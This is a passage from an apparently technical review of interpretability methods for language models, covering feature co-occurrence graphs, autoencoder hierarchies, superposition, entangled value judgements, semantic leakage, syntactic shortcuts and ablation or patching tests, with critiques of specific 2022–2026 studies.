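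Even when topic explains the association between two features, both can still affect the same conclusion. For example, a later layer might use both as evidence that the text is medical. The table rules out a direct statistical link between A and B at the level of sentences, but it does not rule out that the model uses both for the same purpose.

### Co-occurrence graphs

Repeating the count for thousands of features gives a graph, with a node for each feature and an edge for each strong association. Winnicki and colleagues built one from a biology textbook, using Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 65,000 latents at two neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Many active latents respond to punctuation, formatting or general textbook prose, so the team compared the biology text with a history and a geology textbook and shortlisted up to 30,000 latents that were common in the biology text, more typical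 of it than of the others, or concentrated in particular chapters. An automated judge then checked whether each latent's concept was visible in the example sentences, belonged to biology and was distinctive.

They weighted each edge by the Jaccard index, which is the number of units containing both features divided by the number containing either, and kept only each node's strongest neighbours. Chapters on inheritance, biotechnology, the endocrine system and the respiratory system each occupied a different part of the map. The map matched the textbook's structure best when the units were sentences or paragraphs.

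This result is weaker than it looks because the filter had already favoured latents concentrated in particular chapters or subchapters. Winnicki and colleagues acknowledge that they used these divisions in the filtering, though not to lay out the graph. They also tested only one textbook and one pair of layers.

The Jaccard index also doesn't account for how often two features would occur together by chance. For A and B, it is 0.16 across all 10,000 sentences and 0.21 within the medical ones, even though the two features are independent within the medical sentences. Restricting a graph to one domain can therefore strengthen an edge while removing the association between the features it connects. A researcher can avoid this problem by recording the co-occurrence count expected by chance beside each edge.

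Winnicki and colleagues built a second graph with a transcoder, a sparse network that approximates the step from one layer to the next. An edge is strong when a feature in the first layer is active and a transcoder latent that reads its direction fires and writes towards an active feature in the second layer. This graph comes closer to showing a mechanism than co-occurrence does, but it keeps only positive contributions, so it cannot show one feature suppressing another. They also did not change features to test whether their supposed targets changed too.

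*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a better way to connect a graph to behaviour. The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's output on a prompt, then linked neurons that repeatedly contributed together. A community-detection algorithm grouped the linked neurons, and the researchers tested the groups by intervening on them with held-out prompts. They found thousands of groups, which supported behaviours such as grammatical agreement, common expressions and numerical operations. Counting joint contributions instead of joint activity leaves out neurons that fire on a prompt without affecting the output.

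A graph may also add little to simpler data. In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) drew a graph for each of 2,048 latents from GPT-2 Small, a small, old language model. The nodes were tokens that often appeared near the latent's strong activations, and the edges joined tokens that appeared there together. They grouped latents with similar graphs into ten clusters and measured purity, the share of latents whose type (such as mainly letters or mainly punctuation) matched the most common type in their cluster.

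Clusters based on the graphs scored 0.760 on purity, compared with 0.854 for clusters based on a plain count of each latent's top tokens and 0.754 for clusters based on the latents' directions. Putting every latent in a single cluster would score about as well as using the directions, since about three quarters of the latents seem to have been mainly symbolic. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues present the graphs as a complement to token counts because the graphs picked out one mainly alphabetic cluster that the directions missed. But the token counts also found such clusters, and with higher purity.

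### Hierarchies

One way to build a hierarchy of features is to treat a specific feature as the child of a general one if the first nearly always occurs with the second. *CFM* (2026), a paper on vision models, does this by drawing an edge from one concept to another when a weighted conditional probability reaches 0.75. The researchers chose that threshold by inspection, as the lowest value that avoided spurious children, and they report that it transferred well to other autoencoders and datasets. Inspection is a reasonable way to start, but it makes the relations in the graph depend partly on what the researchers find plausible.

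High conditional probability does not ensure that two features are related in meaning. *Tree SAE* (2026) reports pairs in which the supposed parent was active when the child was, although their meanings were unrelated. The paper therefore also requires the decoder directions of both parent and child to align with the representation of the child concept.

Another approach is to build the hierarchy into training. *Digging Deeper* (2026) gives each top-level latent its own small dictionary, whose latents can contribute only while their parent is active. This guarantees that the parent is active whenever a child contributes, so their co-activation is not evidence that the model relates the two concepts.

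Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared six kinds of autoencoder on images. They built the graphs from 500,000 images and evaluated them on another 500,000. Besides checking that an active child comes with an active parent, they asked four further questions:

- Is the child more specific than the parent?
- Are the children of one parent similar to each other?
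- Is the parent usually at least as strong as the child when both are active?
- Do their strengths rise and fall together?

An ordinary TopK autoencoder did well on the first two, so its features could be grouped sensibly, but it did poorly on the last two. Even when both were active, a stronger child feature tended to come with a weaker parent feature. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, and a researcher who records only whether features are active would miss it.

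The choice of autoencoder greatly changed the hierarchy. On embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, most designs gave graphs with few nodes beyond the second level. One Matryoshka design gave 3,341 nodes, 1,147 of them at depth three or more. A design whose training discourages similar features from activating together gave an empty graph. All these graphs describe the same embeddings, so whether a hierarchy appears depends partly on the autoencoder and not only on the vision model. Graph sizes were stable across seeds, but this only shows that each design's bias is consistent.

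A built-in hierarchy did not solve the problem. It guaranteed regular co-activation, but child features were often more abstract than their parents or had no clear meaning. Even the graphs that made sense contained some groups of features whose co-activation was spurious. Grandien and colleagues tested only image data, and they measured meaning by the similarity between embeddings instead of human judgement. It is an open question whether hierarchies from language models would fail in the same ways.

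### Interference as noise

Co-activation leaves out how the model stores the features. To study storage, Elhage and colleagues and Prieto and colleagues both used a network that compresses a list of features *f* into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover it. Feature *i* has a direction wᵢ. The network multiplies each feature's value by its direction, adds up the results, and recovers feature *i* as:

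f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ fⱼ + bᵢ), summed over all j ≠ i

The first term, the signal, is the feature's own value multiplied by the squared length of its direction. The sum is the interference from every other active feature. Each contribution depends on ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩, the cosine similarity of the two directions multiplied by their lengths. The bias bᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero.

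In the main 2022 experiments, features were sparse and independent, so interference carried no information about whether feature *i* was present. The networks did best by keeping interference small and filtering out what remained. Suppose feature *j* contributes 0.2 to the reading of feature *i*. A bias of −0.2 cancels this when *j* is active alone, but the bias also lowers the reading of *i* from 1 to 0.8 when *i* is active alone. The trained networks compensated for such losses by lengthening the directions slightly.

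Negative interference is even easier to remove. If two features have opposite directions and only one is active, the reading of the other falls below zero, and ReLU sets it to zero. The network can thus store two features in one dimension without error, as long as they are never active together. This explains the opposite pairs in the toy models. When the models had more features to store, Elhage and colleagues found other regular shapes, including triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra.

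In their 2022 work, however, Elhage and colleagues did not treat all overlap as noise. When the networks had too little room to keep correlated features at right angles, but enough to avoid merging them, they placed the features close together so that any interference between them was positive. One experiment used three pairs of features, and the members of each pair were always active together. When the features were rare, they formed a hexagon with each pair side by side. As the features became more frequent, each pair collapsed towards a single direction. Elhage and colleagues did not work out when overlap between correlated features would be useful in realistic data.

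### Interference that helps

If two features always occur together, each with a value of 1, a network could give them separate directions of length 1, which takes two dimensions. It could also give them the same direction, each with a squared length of 0.5. Each reading is then half signal and half interference from the other feature, for a total of 1. This uses one dimension, and the squared lengths add up to 1 instead of 2. The disadvantage is that both readings are 0.5 if one feature occurs alone.

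Prieto and colleagues extend this to many features. If the correlations among the features fit within the number of dimensions available, a linear network can reconstruct the features perfectly, and the interference on feature *i* equals (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ, which is the part of the value that the signal leaves out. Real data fit only approximately, and the part that doesn't fit still produces false readings that a ReLU and a negative bias can suppress, so both mechanisms can operate in the same network.

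To test this on text, they used WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia articles. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words, and recorded which of them appeared in each run of 20 lines or paragraphs. This gave about 1.6 million training examples. Each word served as a known feature, so they didn't need a sparse autoencoder, which can introduce distortions.

In the articles, "January" appears more often with "December" and "February" than with "August", and a standard statistical summary of the raw word counts already arranges the months in a circle. A network with 1,000 dimensions learned directions for the months that form the same circle. No two of these directions were at right angles, but a linear decoder still recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The directions for seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards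 the months they occur with.

When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network recovered it at 0.2 instead of 1. When words such as "December" and "Day" were also present, they supplied much of the rest. Interference from other words made the recovered value of "Christmas" more accurate in 81% of the validation examples that contained it. When all twelve months were present, their contributions nearly cancelled out. The network relied even more on context for "Beatles", which it hardly recovered when the word appeared alone but recovered much better when related words were present.

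If the value for "Christmas" includes evidence from "December", the two readings are not independent, and adding them up as separate evidence would count some information twice.

Two conditions encouraged such arrangements. The first was a tight bottleneck, meaning far fewer dimensions than features. With 200 dimensions for 10,000 words, the directions formed clear clusters by meaning, but with 800 the clusters weakened. The second was weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Weight decay favors the solution that uses correlations because that solution needs a total squared length equal only to the number of dimensions. Filtering needs a direction of about unit length for each feature, so its total grows with the number of features. When the team added weight decay to the 800-dimension network, the clusters returned.

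Not every word behaved this way. In one network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted 522 words that a linear decoder could recover and 4,073 that needed the non-linear filter. The 522 were the most frequent words. Even in this favourable setting, helpful interference had a substantial effect but didn't replace filtering.

### What is unproven for large language models

Evidence from transformers is limited. Prieto and colleagues trained a small two-layer one and again found clusters by meaning and a circle of months. However, they trained it to predict which words had already appeared in the passage, a task that rewards storing lists of co-occurring words, as the simpler network also did. A language model predicts the next token, and many of its features are not words.

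The simpler network also had to use the same weights to store and recover features, a constraint that language models don't have. Other researchers have found circles of months and clusters of related features in large language models. The theory would explain them, but other explanations are possible. For example, a model that answers questions about dates might arrange the months in a circle because a circle is useful for calendar arithmetic.

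Prieto and colleagues themselves show that feature geometry can reflect the task rather than co-occurrence. They trained a network to predict the compass direction from one US city to another, using pairs chosen so that no two cities were correlated in the data. The network still learned a map, and a linear probe trained on some cities recovered the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the map's dimensions lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%.

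To show that interference helps a large model, a researcher would need to remove the "December" direction from the model's activations on passages about Christmas and show that later layers then recover "Christmas" less accurately. Nobody yet has a full mathematical account of when a network uses interference and when it filters it out.

### When co-activation and cosine similarity disagree

The two measures tend to agree at a coarse scale. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) grouped a language model's latents by co-occurrence, then trained a classifier to predict each latent's group from its direction alone, with random directions as a control. Of the co-occurrence statistics the paper compared, phi produced the groups that best matched the geometry. This is a reason to use phi, but researchers who choose it for this reason can't also cite the match as independent evidence that the two measures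 agree.

Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues found almost no agreement between their graph clusters and clusters based on direction, with a score of 0.002 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical. They compared the tokens around each latent rather than the co-occurrence of latents, so this does not directly contradict the earlier result, but it suggests that agreement depends on what the researcher counts.

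Cosine similarities need a baseline as well. In a space with *d* dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically differs from zero by about 1/√d, which is 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small. A value of 0.1 isn't necessarily notable, because among the 300 million pairs in a dictionary of 24,576 latents, more than a million would be at least that far from zero if the directions were random. Real latents aren't random and may all share a common component, so a better baseline is the distribution of cosines among other pairs of similar frequency in the same dictionary.

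When two features often co-activate but have a cosine near zero, the model may have had enough room to separate them. In the word experiments, the months moved to right angles as the network grew, even though they co-occurred in the text as much as before. The Roman numerals still had an ordered structure. Topic could also produce this pattern, as it did for A and B. The low cosine doesn't show in either case that the model fails to use the link, since a later layer can combine two features whatever the angle between them.

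The reverse pattern, a high cosine with little co-activation, has more possible causes. Absorption can produce it artificially, and so can counting co-activation by token when the features fire on different tokens of the same sentence. The pattern can also be real, because the concepts may be alternatives, like "sofa" and "couch" when a writer uses only one of them, or nearby values of some quantity, like neighbouring cities on the learned map. A researcher can distinguish these causes by recounting with longer units of text and checking whether the features occur in similar contexts.

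A feature may also have a high cosine with related features even if the model barely represents it. Prieto and colleagues found that words lay among others of related meaning even when the network stored too little to recover them individually (R² below 0.3). A researcher who finds the feature for a rare disease close to those for other diseases should therefore use a probe to check that the model can distinguish that disease from the others.

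### Calling an association unexpected

To judge whether an association is unexpected, researchers first compare it with the training corpus, because a model should reflect the correlations in its data. They label a sample of the text for both concepts, without using the model's features, and calculate phi from the labels with the same unit and the same split by topic as for the features. The circle of months is unsurprising on this test because the raw word counts already contain it. If the features are much more strongly associated than the labels, either the model or the autoencoder has added something. The training data for most commercial models are secret, so researchers have to use a substitute, which may lack a rare link that was present in the original.

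Human raters can separately judge whether people would have thought of the link. They should see the two concepts without the measured score, mixed with unrelated pairs of similar frequency. They should rate the pairs before anyone offers an explanation, because people can find a plausible story for almost any pair. Winnicki and colleagues had an automated system write a phrase for each edge, based on sentences in which both features appeared. Such phrases make a graph easier to read, but their fluency is not evidence that the links are sound.

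Grandien and colleagues give two good test cases from CLIP. One hierarchy placed angels under birds, probably because of the wings and feathers. Another placed swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables under a single "pool" concept. A rater judging only the pictures would find the billiards tables out of place, but might have predicted them after learning that CLIP was trained on captions. Raters therefore need to know what kind of similarity they are judging.

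Comparing models helps to explain why features go together. If the "pool" group comes from language, it should be absent from a vision model trained without text, which a researcher could check by running the same images through both models. Latent numbers don't correspond across models, so the researcher has to match latents by how they respond to the same inputs. A link that appears in only one model may come from that model's data, training or dictionary.

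Agreement between models is harder to interpret. Elhage and colleagues found that correlations in the data strongly influence which features end up sharing space, so models trained on much the same web pages may share the same accidental correlations, and their agreement is not independent evidence. If every model has learned a link that people find odd but that is common in the corpus, the link is a good candidate for a spurious correlation. If the link is absent from the corpus, the two concepts may resemble each other in some way nobody had considered, as the baseball's stitching resembled the inside of a shark's mouth.

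## Testing whether an association changes what the model does

Neither co-activation nor cosine similarity settles whether an association affects what the model does. Testing this takes five steps:

1. Write inputs in which the two properties vary independently, so that one gives no information about the other. Researchers call this an orthogonal design.
2. Ask the model to judge each property separately, and check whether its judgements of one follow the other.
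3. Find a direction for each property in the activations, and check whether the inputs' positions along the two directions are correlated.
4. Change the activations along one direction and see whether judgements of the other property change.
5. Look for other explanations, such as a third property that affects both judgements.

The other steps are hard to interpret without the first, because the two properties may really go together in ordinary text. For example, a model that gave spam emails low marks for both honesty and spelling might be right about both.

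### Moral value, grammar and price

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, applied these steps to three kinds of "good": a good deed, a well-formed sentence and an expensive object. They wrote 17 sentences about different actions (seven good, three neutral and seven bad) and made four versions of each, each with more grammatical errors than the last. The worst version of "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" was "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes".

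This gave 68 sentences. One group of 67 native English speakers rated how moral the sentences were, and another group of 67 rated how grammatical they were. The correlation between the average ratings was .05, so people distinguished the two properties.

A second set of 68 sentences kept the grammar correct and paired each of the same actions with an irrelevant object at four price levels. The kidney donor, for instance, noticed a nurse's watch, which ranged from a $25 Casio to a Patek Philippe.

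Models then rated the sentences on scales from −10 to +10. For Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, morality and grammar ratings correlated at .46. It gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water projects, despite an error in it ("retirement saving" for "retirement savings").

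The distortion affected only Qwen's grammar ratings, which had a correlation of just .72 with human grammar ratings and .45 with human morality ratings. Its morality ratings had a correlation of .97 with human morality ratings and .06 with human grammar ratings, so bad grammar did not make Qwen rate a good deed as less moral.

The evidence about morality comes from 17 actions, each described by four versions of a sentence. The significance tests treat the 68 sentences as separate observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are. However, several other models rated the same sentences without mixing up the two properties, so an oddity in the sentences can't be the whole explanation.

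### Which models showed the effect

The table gives correlations for some of the models that Cho and colleagues tested. A model that distinguished the properties would score near 0 in the first and third columns and near 1 in the others.

| Model | Grammar ratings with human morality ratings | Grammar ratings with human grammar ratings | Price ratings with morality | Price ratings with real price (log) |
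|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (open) | .45 | .72 | .73 | .30 |
| Gemma 3 4B (open) | .41 | .80 | .89 | .03 |
| Gemma 3 27B (open) | .40 | .80 | .14 | .81 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B (open) | .39 | .81 | .89 | .15 |
| Qwen3 32B (open) | .04 | .95 | .34 | .54 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (open) | .07 | .96 | −.03 | .92 |
| GPT-3.5 (closed) | .56 | .70 | .46 | .31 |
| GPT-5.4 nano (closed) | .09 | .96 | .46 | .61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | .09 | .96 | −.01 | .96 |
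| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | .06 | .98 | .00 | .94 |

Differences in general ability may explain the pattern of the grammar effect across models at least as well as openness does. Cho and colleagues describe the effect as found mostly in open models and absent from closed ones, but GPT-3.5, a closed model, has the highest value in the first column, and GPT-OSS 120B, an open one, has almost none. The closed models without the effect are newer than GPT-3.5 and better at rating grammar.

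The price effect also appeared in some small closed models. GPT-5.4 nano rated grammar without moral influence but failed the price test, while Gemma 3 27B did roughly the reverse. A model that passes one of these tests may therefore fail another, so "entangled" better describes a pair of properties in a model than the model as a whole.

The price results are harder to interpret. Cho and colleagues compared the models' ratings with retail prices and did not ask people to rate the objects, so nobody knows whether people would also give a watch a lower price when it appears beside a crime. The scale was also ambiguous, because it ran from near $0 to over $1,000,000 with no instructions for the values between. If the scale is linear, a $7,500 watch should score −9.85, and most of the objects should score close to −10. Where a model lacked a clear interpretation of the scale or information about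 the price, its rating might have depended on the general tone of the sentence instead. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show that the task was still possible.

### Looking inside the model

Cho and colleagues found a difference-of-means direction for each property. For morality, they contrasted 48 sentences about very good actions with 48 about very bad ones. They checked the direction on 464 other moral scenarios with human ratings, and on properties unrelated to value, such as the size of animals. Positions along the direction correlated with the moral ratings but not with animal size.

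In Qwen2.5 7B, the 68 sentences' positions along the morality and grammar directions were most correlated at layer 21, where the correlation was .75. The asymmetry appeared there too, with positions along the grammar direction depending on both grammar and morality, and positions along the morality direction depending only on morality.

Other results show that such correlations do not always predict behaviour. In early layers of the same model, positions along the morality and price directions had a correlation of .37, but by layer 17 it was −.80. The layer 17 correlation alone would suggest that good deeds make objects seem cheaper to the model, but they raised its price ratings. In Qwen3 14B, the morality of a sentence clearly affected its position along the grammar direction but had no significant effect on the model's grammar ratings.

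To test for causal influence, the team changed the activations along the morality direction while the model rated the sentences:

x′ = x − α d (d · x)

Here *x* is the activation and *d* is the direction, scaled to length 1. With α = 1, this is ordinary ablation. It did not reliably change the morality ratings, so Cho and colleagues used α = 2, which reverses the component of *x* along *d* without changing its size. They call this double ablation, although it removes nothing from the activation.

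In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, reversing the morality direction lowered the correlation between the model's morality ratings and human ones from .92 to .68. Grammar ratings moved closer to human ratings in some middle layers, and the correlation of price ratings with real prices rose from .20 to .55 at the best layer. Results were similar in two other open models, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B, and ratings on the control tasks did not change consistently. This is good evidence that moral information was interfering with the other judgements. Cho and colleagues' claim that the intervention "repaired" the confusion seems too strong, because .55 is still far below the correlation for the best models and the morality ratings got worse.

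The need to reverse the direction suggests that it carries only part of the model's moral information. A real network is more complicated, but suppose the model's grammar rating is G + cM, where G is the true grammar score, M is the moral score, and the two are uncorrelated with equal variance. The correlation between the rating and G is then 1/√(1 + c²). If all of the moral influence came through the direction, reversing it would give G − cM, which has the same correlation with G, so the ratings would not improve. Reversal helps only if some of the influence does not come through the direction. If half does and half does not, the reversed half cancels the other half. The morality ratings also support this interpretation, since they still followed human judgement fairly well after the reversal.

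### Rival explanations

Immoral acts and ungrammatical sentences are both relatively rare in text, so a model might give low ratings to any text it assigns a low probability. Cho and colleagues tested this with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a string of words is under a model. In Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity had a correlation of −.589 with grammar ratings but only −.149 with morality ratings.

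They then recalculated the correlation between morality and grammar ratings with perplexity held constant. The paper reports a highly significant correlation of .0491, but a correlation that small can't be highly significant with only 68 sentences. The figure is presumably a misprint for .491, since the other correlations imply a value of about .47. The correlation was .40 on sentences chosen to have similar perplexity at every level of grammar. Perplexity therefore explains little of the effect, at least in the one model they checked.

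A more serious possibility is that the morality direction represents emotional tone, from pleasant to unpleasant, and has little to do with morality as such. The "good" sentences used to derive it describe heroic rescues, and the "bad" ones include nuclear and biological attacks. The control properties (animal size, the temperature of US states and the wetness of weather) are all fairly neutral in tone, so they can't separate tone from morality. A better control would use events that are pleasant or unpleasant but involve no moral choice, such as winning a lottery or losing a house in an earthquake. If these shifted the grammar ratings as much as good and bad deeds did, the model would be entangling grammar with tone. Cho and colleagues suggest that the effect arises because models learn from text that uses "good" and other emotionally loaded words for many different things, which fits either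 explanation. They found similar internal correlations in models that had only been through pre-training, so later training on human preferences is not needed to produce them.

The paper also tests whether superposition causes the entanglement. If models mix up kinds of value because they have too few dimensions to separate them, larger models should do it less. Across the models compared, the correlation between entanglement and parameter count was .03 for grammar and −.08 for price. The width of the activations made no difference either. The paper treats these results as evidence against superposition.

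The inference is weak. Superposition depends on the number of dimensions relative to the number of features, and a larger model may well learn more features too. Directions can also overlap for reasons other than a shortage of dimensions. In the word experiments of Prieto and colleagues, weight decay also promoted overlap.

The comparison also mixes model families that differ in much besides size. Within some families, the price effect shrinks as models grow, from .89 in Gemma 3 4B to .14 in Gemma 3 27B, and from .28 in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to −.01 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google has not published the sizes of the Gemini models, so the comparison of parameter counts could not include them. This trend isn't evidence for superposition, because larger models have also learned more prices. The grammar effect hardly changes between the same two Gemma models. The role of superposition will remain open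 until someone runs a fair test, which would mean training models of different widths on the same data in the same way.

### Irrelevant details that colour the answer

The price results are an instance of semantic leakage, in which the meaning of an irrelevant part of a prompt affects the answer. For example, a model might be more likely to give a woman's hobby as baking if her surname is Baker. The model has learned to connect the two words, even though the surname isn't evidence about her hobby.

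The simplest test is to change only the irrelevant word in many prompts and compare the answers. As a control, the replacement should be equally irrelevant but lack the suspected meaning, because almost any change to a prompt can alter an answer a little. For the surname, the researcher could compare "Baker" with "Parker" and count how often each leads to an answer about bread or cakes. If several people rate the answers without seeing the surname, it can't bias their ratings.

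Cho and colleagues ran a slightly different test, in which no object appeared with both a good and a bad action. Watches, for example, appeared only with the kidney donation, and wall clocks only with the sale of fake cancer medication. This pairing is unlikely to explain correlations as high as .89, because morality and real price were almost uncorrelated across the set. But using the same Casio watch in both sentences would directly measure how many points the action's morality shifts the model's price rating.

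Some models from 2026 still had leakage of this kind, though the strongest ones in the table did not. This result covers only ratings of price. An irrelevant word can affect the answer to an open-ended request in many more ways than it can affect a number between −10 and 10.

### When sentence structure becomes tied to a subject

Models can also associate a topic with the grammatical form of a sentence. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied this with syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. In their opening example, a model answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template but is meaningless.

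To create such a link on purpose, they fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 examples built from facts in Wikipedia. The facts fell into four domains (places, people, organisations and creative works), and each type of fact had its own template. The team then changed the prompts in several ways. They replaced key words with synonyms, replaced them with antonyms, put in random words with the same parts of speech (the "disfluent" version), or reworded the sentence completely. They tried each version with the template that the fact had in training and with one from another domain. The accuracies for two of the models were:

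| Prompt | 7B, own template | 7B, other domain's template | 13B, own template | 13B, other domain's template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | .92 | .51 | .94 | .40 |
| Synonyms | .91 | .43 | .93 | .42 |
| Antonyms | .90 | .49 | .93 | .56 |
| Disfluent | .22 | .27 | .13 | .24 |
| Paraphrase | .75 | .63 | .84 | .50 |

Accuracy roughly halved when a familiar fact appeared in another domain's template, and the larger model did no better. Replacing the linking words with antonyms in the original template barely reduced accuracy, which suggests that the models made little use of those words' meaning.

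But the models must have relied on more than the pattern of parts of speech, because their accuracy was very low on the disfluent prompts, which kept the same template. They may have relied on the pattern together with words that made some sense in it. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is therefore not typical of the results.

The learned link may also not have been spurious. To remove other clues to the domain, Shaib and colleagues worded every template neutrally, such as "X has an association with Y", which doesn't indicate whether the answer should be a country, an occupation or a composer. The template was often the best clue available, so training rewarded models for using it. The experiment shows that models can learn to depend on sentence structure, but not that they would rely on structure over meaning if the prompt's meaning were clear.

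Shaib and colleagues then looked for the effect in existing models, using tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions. On sentiment classification with synonyms substituted, OLMo-2 7B's accuracy was .85 in domain and .48 cross-domain, GPT-4o's was .69 and .36, and GPT-4o mini's was 1.00 and .44. Llama 4 Maverick scored .33 in both settings, but it scored .84 and .81 when deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They read the last two scores as a sign of memorised answers.

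These gaps are less informative than they look because of how the team sorted the prompts. They counted a question-template pair as in-domain if the model answered the original wording correctly, and as cross-domain if it answered incorrectly. Swapping in a few synonyms barely changes the prompt, so the model will tend to repeat its original result, right or wrong. Any model that is sensitive to wording for any reason would show a gap. A cleaner method would use the training data to assign templates to domains before looking at the model's answers.

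The samples may also be very small. GPT-4o mini's four in-domain scores on sentiment (1.00, .50, .25 and .88) are all multiples of one eighth, rounded to two decimal places, which would fit a test of only eight examples per score. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama results speculative because they could not confirm that those models were trained on FlanV2. They also did not test reasoning models. The fine-tuning experiment provides better evidence, but only for the narrower claim that a model can learn such a link.

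### One direction can carry several features

An intervention shows the effect of changing a direction, but the researcher still has to establish what the direction represents. If the morality direction in Qwen also represents emotional tone, reversing it reverses both, and the researcher can't tell from better grammar ratings whether morality or tone was interfering with them.

Changing even a clean direction will disturb features that overlap with it. Suppose an activation contains only a second feature, at strength 1, whose direction has a cosine similarity of *c* with the direction being changed. Under the formula above, the second feature's strength, measured along its own direction, becomes 1 − αc². If *c* is .5, ordinary ablation lowers it to .75 and double ablation lowers it to .5. A researcher might then conclude that the model used the first feature when the damage came from weakening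 the second. Repeating the intervention with other directions that overlap similarly with the second feature helps show which feature was responsible. Random directions are too weak a control because in a large space they overlap with almost nothing.

A single latent can also match two features. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a toy network to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions. The network stored 22 of them well, some in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. For each of these 22 features, a sparse autoencoder trained on the network's activations had a latent with an absolute cosine similarity of at least .90, so by the usual standard it had recovered them all.

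Two of those latents never fired when their feature was present. For example, features 1 and 8 pointed in opposite directions, and the autoencoder had learned one latent for the line they shared. Latents can't be negative, so this one fired on every sample with feature 1 and on none with feature 8. Ablating it did nothing to feature 8 because the latent was already zero on those samples.

The toy network stored feature 8 and reconstructed it in its output. Ablating the latent had no effect because of the autoencoder, so it would have been wrong to conclude that the network didn't use the feature. Steering such a latent to a negative value, which never happens in normal use, brought out the opposite feature with little effect on the others. Steering therefore showed a strong influence on the same feature that ablating the same latent had not detected.

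Bal's headline figure is that 17 of the 22 best-matching latents (77%) in a poorly trained autoencoder were inert, but only one of those 17 passed the .90 threshold. In a later run with tighter control of random variation, 18 features passed and three of their latents were inert, as were two of the 22 in the well-trained autoencoder. These rates come from a toy network and are weak evidence about larger ones. Before interpreting an ablation that changed nothing, researchers can easily check, in any network, how often the latent fires when the concept is present. Steering needs a similar check on its sign, since Bal's first version pushed some latents the wrong way and recorded an effect of exactly zero.

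### Other routes to the same answer

A model may also give the same answer after an ablation because it has another way to reach it. The information may already have been in two places (redundancy), or a later part of the network may change its output in response to the loss (compensation). A small effect therefore does not mean that the model normally ignores the feature.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Munigety trained a small autoencoder on one layer and found latents that responded to particular names when they were the right answer. Each latent averaged 30 to 52 in that case, and 0 to 7 when its name was the giver's.

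Ablating one of these latents lowered the correct name's lead over the wrong one by an average of 0.67 logits (the raw scores from which a model calculates probabilities), but only on sentences where the latent's own name was the answer. So the latents had some causal influence, of the kind their labels suggested. But when Munigety ablated 15 of them at once, the average lead fell only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still got 98% of the sentences right.

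Munigety attributes this to redundant pathways, but an incomplete ablation could also explain it. The 15 latents accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activation, and the other 1,009 may have contained much of the same information about names. Accuracy after the ablation can't distinguish these explanations. A researcher would first need to remove everything at that layer from which a probe could read the name, then compare the output of later components with and without the ablation. If their contributions change to make up for the lost information, the model is compensating.

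In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two sentences that differ only in the names, copies one component's output from the first run into the second, and measures how far the second answer moves towards the first. In the same network, copying the output of a single attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, moved the answer the whole way (1.02 times the original difference). The name information at that point clearly mattered, even though ablating the latents had suggested that the model could perform almost as well without them.

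### Features that are readable but have little effect

When Munigety changed the sentences to a new form ("After Mary and Tom arrived at the shop, it was Tom who handed a drink to"), the name latents still fired almost as strongly. They also still perfectly separated sentences in which their name was the answer from sentences without the name. But the average effect of ablating them fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits, and the effect of ablating the latent that responded to "Sid" fell from 0.85 to 0.08. The attention head from the patching test was almost as influential as before, at 0.96.

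A latent like the one for "Sid" could still be useful for monitoring which name the model is about to produce, but it would be a poor choice for changing the answer. Researchers who want to use a latent for both purposes have to test it for each, on more than one phrasing. The same applies to the supposed reasoning features in the next section.

Munigety also found that more selective latents tended to have weaker effects, with a correlation of −.56. Selectivity here means a latent's average value when its name is the answer divided by its value when its name is the giver's. The "Sid" latent had a ratio of 321 and an effect of 0.34 logits, while the "Jane" latent had a ratio of 19 and an effect of 1.16 logits.

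With only ten latents, a correlation of that size is not significant at the usual 5% level, and the latent for "Dan", which had the lowest ratio, also had a weak effect. The ratio becomes huge whenever the second value is close to zero, whatever the latent does. The results don't support the common practice of ranking latents by selectivity and studying the ones at the top, though they also don't show that selective latents are generally less important.

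Evidence from published autoencoders is still limited. Bal checked one for GPT-2 Small against 83 concepts, and only seven had a latent that passed the similarity threshold. One of the seven was inert, so the true rate of inert latents could be anywhere from under 1% to over 50%. The check also found a handful of latents that were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. Ablating one of these would provide very little evidence about any particular concept, however close the match appeared.

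## Interpreting a model's reasoning and beliefs

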